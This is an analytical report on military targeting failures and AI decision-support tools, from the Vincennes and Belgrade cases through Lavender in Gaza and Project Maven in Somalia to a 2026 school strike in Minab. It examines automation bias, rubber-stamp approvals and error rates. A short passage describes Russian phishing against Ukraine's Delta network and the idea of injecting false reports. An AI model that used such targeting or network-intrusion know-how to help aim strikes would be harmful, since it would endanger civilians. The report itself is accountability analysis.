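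The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the airliner. Ships can send an aircraft a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The airliner sent the same Mode III code, a type that civil aircraft use, throughout its flight. But one operator saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, and announced an F-14. He had aimed the query at the airfield and selected the airliner on his screen. The equipment did not automatically move the query with the airliner, so the query stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. If so, the operator attached a real code to the wrong aircraft.

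The second mistake was about altitude. The tapes show the airliner climbing until the missiles hit it, but in the last minute a petty officer told the captain's team over the internal circuit that the plane was descending, as an attacker might.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 9,000 to 10,000 feet, climbing | 9,000 feet; already descending, according to another |
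| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet; 6,000 to 7,000 feet |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so that reading cannot explain the decision to fire. One operator apparently misremembered the reading as having come earlier.

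Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists to explain such differences. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously alters the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer might have confused altitude with range when reading his display, or he might have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

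Anyone could have checked the altitude on a small readout at his console, but the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched did not show it. Rogers's air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him but passed on the petty officer's report without looking. He told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Some people doubted the identification. One officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft was commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Aboard the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two sailors thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims. They say they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, though it was flying towards Rogers's.

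#### What Aegis had identified

Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from the accident, but the inquiry supports neither of their accounts. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. An article from the Stanley Center says that Aegis wrongly identified it as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much.

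An operator first labeled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Its operators could not tell from the radar how large a contact was. Aegis did have the correct altitude and transponder code, but the code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can also send Mode III codes. The crew overlooked or misread correct data, but they did not reject a correct identification, because Aegis had not made one. The case is therefore a weaker example of algorithm aversion than the usual account suggests.

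It is uncertain whether an accurate altitude report would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still attack and the crew would have kept treating it as hostile.

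The role of the track number is also uncertain. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but its number soon changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away, and one operator opened that record for five seconds. Anyone who used the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft. Two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, which are much closer to the other aircraft's 448 than to the airliner's 380 or so, though this may be a coincidence. Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up had occurred on the data link, because two aircraft never held the number 4131 at once, but a person could still have used the old number.

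### The embassy in Belgrade

Anyone on the Vincennes who looked could see the aircraft's correct altitude, but none of the databases available to the officers who reviewed the Belgrade target had the Chinese embassy's new address.

Zakaria (1999) reported in *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* that the intended target, a Yugoslav military supply agency, was only about 300 yards from the embassy. An intelligence officer had the agency's street address but did not know which building it was, so he estimated its position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets. This method may find the right neighbourhood but is not accurate enough for aiming a bomb.

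The CIA proposed the target, the only one it nominated during the campaign, while the Pentagon and NATO did nearly all the planning for the strike, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). The planners therefore received coordinates that others had worked out, and they could not tell from the numbers how rough the method had been. Part of the later check was circular, because staff compared the target's coordinates with a database entry based on the same work.

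Suppose three people review a target, and each would miss a wrong location one time in five. If they investigate independently, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. If they all miss it because of a gap in the same database, that figure rises to 20%. These rates are invented, but they show why the number of signatures on a target file is a poor measure of its accuracy.

According to The Independent, CIA officials later found up-to-date maps at their own agency that the military planners had not consulted. Buying another database would not have solved this problem, because the government already had the correct information.

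The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. China at first rejected the American explanation, arguing that American weapons were too advanced for such an accident. But precision only makes bombs more likely to hit the address they are aimed at, even if that address is wrong.

CIA director George Tenet told Congress that no single organisation or person had caused the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*), though he was still deciding whom to hold responsible. His account is plausible for an error that passed through several offices, but it makes it hard to say who should have stopped it.

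### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined three friendly-fire incidents. Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy one.

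The best account of a single incident is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

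The British board listed eight contributory factors, and several of them had made the symbol look more trustworthy than it was:

- Patriot's software used broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado matched them.
- The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and no cockpit warning told the crew.
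- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The missing reply could look like evidence of an enemy missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not have answered the query either. The equipment the crew needed to consult someone with a wider view of the airspace had not arrived.

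Training also encouraged the crew to fire. The board found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that their exercises did not focus on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile.

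The Defense Science Board found the same problem in the wider use of Patriot. The Army had designed a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, but in the 30 days of the war Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. The system misidentified the second aircraft that a Patriot shot down as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy.

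Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the objects in these 11 engagements were friendly. As with launchers in a large search area, this percentage is a better guide to whether to believe a "missile" symbol than the share of all coalition flights shot down, which was about one in 20,500.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, later studied the human side of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised training that drilled crews in routines instead of building expertise, and argued that people are poorly suited to supervising an automatic system for long periods. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It similarly concludes that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation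 bias into an organisation. It adds that efforts to reduce this bias can work, although accidents remain possible.

### Why one remedy would not fit all three

An order to trust the screen might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, at least with the altitude, but it would have reinforced the Patriot battery's mistake. An order to check every report against a database would not have helped in Belgrade, where the databases were the problem. The advice to "keep a human in the loop" fits none of the cases well, because people made or approved all three decisions.

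Correcting one kind of error can also make the opposite one more likely. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Afterwards, the Navy revised its rules to make clear that captains in the Gulf did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty counted the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers fourteen months later.

Most of the changes after the three accidents were specific. Fogarty recommended giving the large Aegis screens an option to show altitude, finding a way to make the identification query follow the selected aircraft, and including simulated airliners in training. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The defence secretary approved the recommendations as amended, and nobody was punished. Crist had issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air-defence adviser, but the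 secretary ordered him to withdraw it.

After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, deputy defence secretary John Hamre promised Congress new targeting procedures (Hamre, 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). The CIA dismissed one officer in 2000 and reprimanded six others. After the Tornado shootdown, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for all kinds of transponder failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was making these changes.

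The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to do so.

### What inquiries cannot measure

An inquiry can establish how one failure happened, often in more detail than any experiment, but it cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators start with a disaster. Any other crews that looked at their readouts and held their fire would not have prompted an inquiry.

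Fogarty's findings include a little of the missing background. American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the control centre in Oman in one week that July. Many never came near a warship, but crews evidently left the great majority alone. This shows how unrepresentative the downed flight was, though it doesn't excuse the mistake on the Vincennes.

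Errors that a system prevents are even harder to count. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused any damage or deaths. A slower system that left more time for doubt might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through, and the inquiries had no way to test this.

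Investigators can also lack evidence about the failure itself. The Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. On the Vincennes, the tapes recorded what operators at many consoles had selected, but not what Rogers and his two closest advisers had done at theirs. Fogarty had to rely on memory for those three, although memory was also the source of the mistaken account that the airliner was descending at 7,800 feet before the launch.

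The investigators' employers also had an interest in the result. Fogarty, a Central Command officer, found no negligence by any American sailor, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, although its crew had claimed in radio warnings that it was in international waters. The tapes are therefore stronger evidence than the judgments about blame. An inquiry into a strike planned with modern software would need similar recordings of what each person, including the officer who gave the final approval, saw and opened.

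## What the record from Gaza, Ukraine, Syria and Somalia shows

No public recordings like those from the Vincennes exist for the wars in which armed forces have used AI to find targets. The evidence from Gaza comes mostly from anonymous intelligence officers, and the evidence from Somalia is mostly counts of strikes and deaths. A few accounts from Ukraine and Syria each follow a single strike from detection to attack. These sources describe people using the software in real wars, which no experiment can do, but they rarely show which strikes depended on it.

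### What Lavender and the Gospel do

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings to strike, and its Lavender system lists people. The Conversation cites a report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and says Israel's AI produces up to 100 targets a day.

The main account of Lavender is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such systems for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the software scores nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants, and that the army sets the score at which it treats someone as a suspect. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the intelligence unit Unit 8200 developed Lavender, which listed as many as 37,000 people.

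A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when a marked person returns home, often to a family. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, described a similar danger in American strikes at night and around dawn. He points out in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* that a target is easier to find at home at those hours, when children and other relatives may be there too.

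### The 10% error rate

The army approved wide use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90% of them correct, according to Ynetnews. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were not militants. The real number could be higher or lower, because the checkers had to decide who counted as a militant. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

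The software scores each person, and commanders choose the score at which a person is marked. When they lower it, the average error rate can also understate the share of mistakes among the people added. Suppose a strict setting marks 20,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a looser one marks 37,000, 10% of them wrongly. (Only the 37,000 and the 10% come from the reporting.) Mistakes rise from 1,000 to 3,700, so 2,700 of the 17,000 added people, or 16%, are marked wrongly.

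### Twenty seconds for each target

Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence, according to the extract from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024). One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

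That check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss nearly every man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI*, but it called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), its position is that the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. That could be formally true even if an analyst approved a target in 20 seconds. The disagreement is about what the analyst did before approving, and the software's logs might settle it by showing which files people opened and for how long.

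Six anonymous officers are a small sample of a large force, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one of them. Their motives make the testimony somewhat stronger, though. Abraham told GIJN that some of his sources in the security forces are whistleblowers who want Israelis to know what is happening, while others talk openly because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. The second group has little reason to make the army look careless.

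Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. They make this point in a footnote and do not examine the testimony, so it does little to refute the reports about how long reviews took. It is more convincing as an explanation for cursory checks, because if commanders had decided that 90% was good enough, an officer who checked only a target's sex was applying their policy.

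This makes the Israeli case a doubtful example of automation bias. The American artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" is a clearer one, because nothing in GZERO Media's account suggests that he had orders to skip the checks. Better training or a better display might help someone like him. But an officer whose superiors have said thorough checks are unnecessary may already know that the software makes mistakes, and would need different orders.

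### Software errors and permitted deaths

Lavender's error rate does not measure how many other people a strike may kill. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

A hypothetical set of 100 strikes on homes shows how much the two matter. Each strike kills the marked person and five civilians.

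| | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of marked people are not militants | 90 | 510 |
| The software makes no mistakes | 100 | 500 |
| 10% mistakes, but only two others die in each strike | 90 | 210 |

Perfect software would save ten civilians, while a stricter limit on deaths would save 300. But this comparison leaves out that the software can supply far more names than analysts could find by hand, and a permissive limit does more damage with 37,000 names than with 500.

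Intelligence officers also described demands for more targets. One said that superiors were "always pressuring us", according to Ynetnews. In a 2021 book quoted by Progressive Hub, a writer whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200 had described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Lavender removed the bottleneck in finding them, and by the officers' account, the army's rules then removed much of the bottleneck in approving them.

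The war's overall death toll does not show how much each of these causes contributed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compared the militant deaths in an internal army database with the Gaza Health Ministry's total of 53,000 deaths as of May 2025. The calculation counts any fighter missing from the database as a civilian. It also covers everyone killed in the war, including by ground troops and in strikes that did not involve Lavender. A share that high is compatible with the 10% error rate, as the example shows, but does not confirm it.

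### Ukraine's artillery and mapping systems

Ukraine has mostly used decision-support software against an army with tanks, guns and launchers. Kahn and colleagues name three systems that combine reports from the battlefield and offer recommendations:

- Delta is the shared map of the front.
- Kropyva runs on tablets, shows units their position and calculates how to aim artillery.
- GIS Arta takes the position of a target and works out which guns in range should fire at it. People often compare it to a ride-hailing app, which similarly sends the most suitable car.

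In 2022, news reports credited GIS Arta with cutting the time between detecting a target and firing on it from about 20 minutes to about one. The one-minute figure probably covers only choosing a gun and passing on the order, since a shell can take around a minute to fly 20 kilometres. The saving is still valuable against a launcher that drives off after firing.

American intelligence also reached Ukrainian gunners quickly in at least one case. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the United States reported what it believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. She had also heard that the Americans could identify such launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. This one success does not show how often tips arrived too late or described the wrong vehicle.

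Washington called these tips "points of interest" rather than targets because it did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. The Ukrainians therefore had to decide whether each object was a lawful target, with little time and perhaps without the original image. The label could also leave each side assuming that the other had checked.

Camouflage limits what the software can find. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose drones can steer themselves towards a target. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was talking about drones, not Delta or the artillery systems, but a shared map has the same gap if its reports come from cameras that miss hidden vehicles.

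Russian hackers have tried to get into these networks. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that Delta users were receiving messages, including from a compromised defence ministry account, with instructions to update a security certificate. The supposed update was malware that stole files and browser data. In August 2023 Britain, the United States and their intelligence partners described Russian malware that collected data from Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices.

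Both campaigns were attempts to steal information. A stolen Delta login could show an enemy where Ukrainian units are and what they know. An intruder who could also add reports might place a false launcher on the map and draw artillery fire to that spot. Combining data in one system gives an intruder more to gain from either attack, although a force that relies on radio and paper loses secrets too.

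### The vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. That night, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. American helicopters attacked their vehicle about 300 metres from the compound, near the village of Barisha, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

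*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and The Intercept, links the attack to Project Maven. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. The account of the detection comes from Manson's 2026 book about Maven, while Barakat told his story to the American broadcaster NPR. The link therefore depends on both accounts describing the same vehicle, which the place and time make likely.

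The software seems to have worked as intended. It detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, which an accuracy test would count as a success. But nobody on the American side had to consider whether the vehicle was a threat until the software flagged it, and the three men might have reached home if it had stayed unnoticed.

A detection also gives little information about who is inside a vehicle. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, which made some of Maven's early algorithms, at one point reduced the categories to two, "people" and "vehicles", because finer distinctions were too hard. An object could be as small as three pixels. The algorithms could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, though experienced drone analysts could. It is unclear which version was used at Barisha, and Manson stresses that the early cases do not represent today's software.

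The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. The public therefore has no official account of what the commander saw on the screen, how long he had to decide or why he thought the vehicle was hostile.

Manson's access to Maven's developers affects how far to trust such stories. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's founding chief, Drew Cukor, spoke to her every Friday for a year. People who built a system have reason to exaggerate its successes, so their accounts of its failures deserve more trust. The Barisha story could count as either, because someone proud of the software could tell the story of the missed vehicle as a success.

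### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after its arrival, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the Intercept's version of the investigation. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

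| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a rise in deaths per strike.

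The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

#### How Airwars counts

Airwars works mainly from a distance. *Appendix A* (2023), a compilation of its Somalia data, lists the sources as American and Somali news media, US military statements, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Amnesty, official replies to information requests, and Somali posts on Twitter. It counts 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda. The US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245 of them, and the remaining 84 depend on other evidence.

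The count of civilian deaths in Somalia depends on the standard of proof. For the whole US campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 244 to 407 deaths in local reports, 91 to 167 in reports that Airwars rates as fair or the US military has confirmed, and five that the military accepts.

The before-and-after figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the lower estimate of 91 for almost nineteen years. Unless Airwars has since revised its records, the comparison must include reports that Airwars considers weaker. Including them could distort the comparison if reporting improved between the two periods. By 2019 Amnesty International was investigating strikes in Somalia, which may have revealed deaths that would have gone unnoticed earlier.

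A count of civilian deaths also misses some targeting errors. In September 2016 an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces, according to Shabibi. Better software might prevent this kind of misidentification. The strike falls within the "before" period, but it adds nothing to the total of 25 because the dead were fighters.

#### The change in strike rules

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed Obama-era rules that required near certainty before a strike. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that approval moved from the White House to lower levels of command. Commanders could therefore strike more often, with less certainty about civilians, whatever software they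 used.

The timing suggests that the rules affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes during Barack Obama's eight years as president, an average of six a year. AFRICOM carried out 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Most of the increase therefore came in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for a month at most. The sources count strikes differently, and the average hides changes during Obama's presidency, but the increase clearly began before Maven could have caused it.

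AFRICOM gave another explanation, saying that Somali forces had become more capable and active and were getting better at using information from one raid to find further targets. Maven could also have contributed by finding more targets in drone footage. Shabibi acknowledges that several things changed at once and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The current "before" period mixes fifteen months of stricter rules with nine months of looser ones, so splitting the records into three periods would make a better test than splitting them into two. The first period would end in March 2017, the second would run to December under the looser rules but without Maven, and the third would have both the looser rules and Maven. Even then, the middle period would include few strikes, and Somali forces would still have been changing.

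#### The claim that AI protects civilians

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures do not support that claim, because total deaths and deaths per strike both rose. They do not disprove it either, because looser rules might have raised deaths per strike even further if Maven had not helped crews to tell people apart.

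The early software is unlikely to have brought a large benefit. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation of models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new and uncertain terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

The choice of Somalia also weakens the evidence. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that the risks of a mistake were lower there. The risks to the programme were lower because a mistake in Somalia was less likely to cause a scandal, but that also made anyone less likely to investigate and record it. The Pentagon knows which strikes used Maven, so it could make a much better comparison between strikes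 with and without it under the same rules, but that information remains classified.

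## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the south-east of the country. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Much more is known about this strike than about those in Somalia. Reporters have traced the database entry that made the school a target, and officials have described how staff at Central Command (CENTCOM) relied on the Maven Smart System (MSS) beforehand. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the account depends on anonymous sources.

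### How the school came to have a military record

In 2013, satellite images showed the school building and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) inside the same compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

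An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a reprint of a June Bloomberg story. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database entry, which still described an IRGC naval facility.

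The official database was MIDB, the decades-old record of foreign military forces. It holds the military's no-strike lists as well as its target lists, so one wrong entry could both put the school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike lists. Its replacement, MARS, is already in use, but the full move is years behind schedule.

It is unclear what the targeting staff saw at the site. The New York Times found that they had used seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV adds that it did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the fence and the playground. The image may have been somewhat older than reported, or nobody may have examined it for signs of a school. A new photograph would have solved the problem if the image was too old, but not necessarily if nobody was looking for a school.

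### The weeks before the strike

On 7 July CNN reported that entries in MIDB and MARS had shown that the information on some Iranian targets was years old and needed checking again. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency", because the commanders wanted target lists ready for the start of the war.

Analysts had tried to update the records but did not finish in time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that they started with mobile targets and the most threatening sites, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. That order makes sense if the main concern is missing a launcher, which can move within minutes. It protects civilians less well, because much of the information on the opening targets was more than ten years old, and a fixed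 site can change its use in that time.

The schedule got tighter in late February, when the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a second Bloomberg report, from September.

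American doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that CENTCOM vetted targets before the war. That does not establish whether anyone vetted the entry for the school or, if they did, whether they opened a recent image.

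#### The missing civilian-harm specialists

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, according to officials involved in the inquiry. The Pentagon had set up teams of these specialists under President Biden. The Public's Radio describes their work as checking that targets are military, helping draw up no-strike lists, and advising commanders on where civilians live and which smaller weapons would do less harm.

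ProPublica found that about 200 people once worked on this mission and that the administration has removed around 90% of them. CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts. It is unclear how many of those posts were filled on 28 February.

One former Pentagon official said the cuts may have led to the strike, according to Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. Wes Bryant, a former senior adviser in the programme, told ProPublica that he could not help thinking of what-ifs. Former staff naturally believe their work mattered, so their opinion is weaker evidence than the finding that no specialist looked at the site.

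#### The missiles

The strike happened on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week, and the building was full. The governor of Hormozgan province said it happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, though the legal website Just Security mentions a third strike.

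The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk. The research group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the IRGC base next door on the same day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, as The Intercept (2026) noted.

Later reports on the strike suggest that the school building was labeled as military and that the missiles hit what staff had aimed them at, as the bombs did at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Early accounts, such as KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, described an attack meant for a nearby IRGC facility, which might suggest that a missile missed.

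### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) gives Iranian state media's count, and *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) gives Bloomberg's most recent count.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
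| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Washington Post, March, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Bloomberg, June, in the Los Angeles Times | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, October, in The Straits Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The two most exact counts disagree about the adults as well as the children. State media counted 14 adults, while Amnesty's figures leave 36 people who were not children. In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie cited a breakdown that also adds up to 156. The Iranian news agency Mehr reported that he listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to get their children out, a school driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. If that list is right, state media counted too few teachers and too many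 children.

Some people doubted the Iranian figures altogether. In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said that nobody outside the regime had confirmed them and that the number of graves did not match (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The American government had not confirmed a toll either. Bloomberg's later figure of at least 123 children killed is lower than the state media's, but it is still the most children killed in any American targeting error this century.

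### Who says what, and how they know

CNN's July report relied on three people familiar with the commanders' decisions. Bloomberg's September report drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Many newspapers then repeated Bloomberg's findings without adding independent evidence. CNN and Bloomberg may have shared some sources.

CNN and Bloomberg both reported old records, an analyst's note in an unconnected tool, and the staff cuts. They differ more on what went wrong at the end. CNN's sources said senior commanders had warnings but set them aside, while Bloomberg's described many smaller mistakes, including by staff who relied too heavily on AI. Both accounts can be true if they concern different people.

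In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike on a sports complex and homes killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

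The American government has never given its own full account of the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings (KTNV). In June he said that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence might have been the cause, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report and suggested, without evidence, that images of the missile fragments might be "AI generated".

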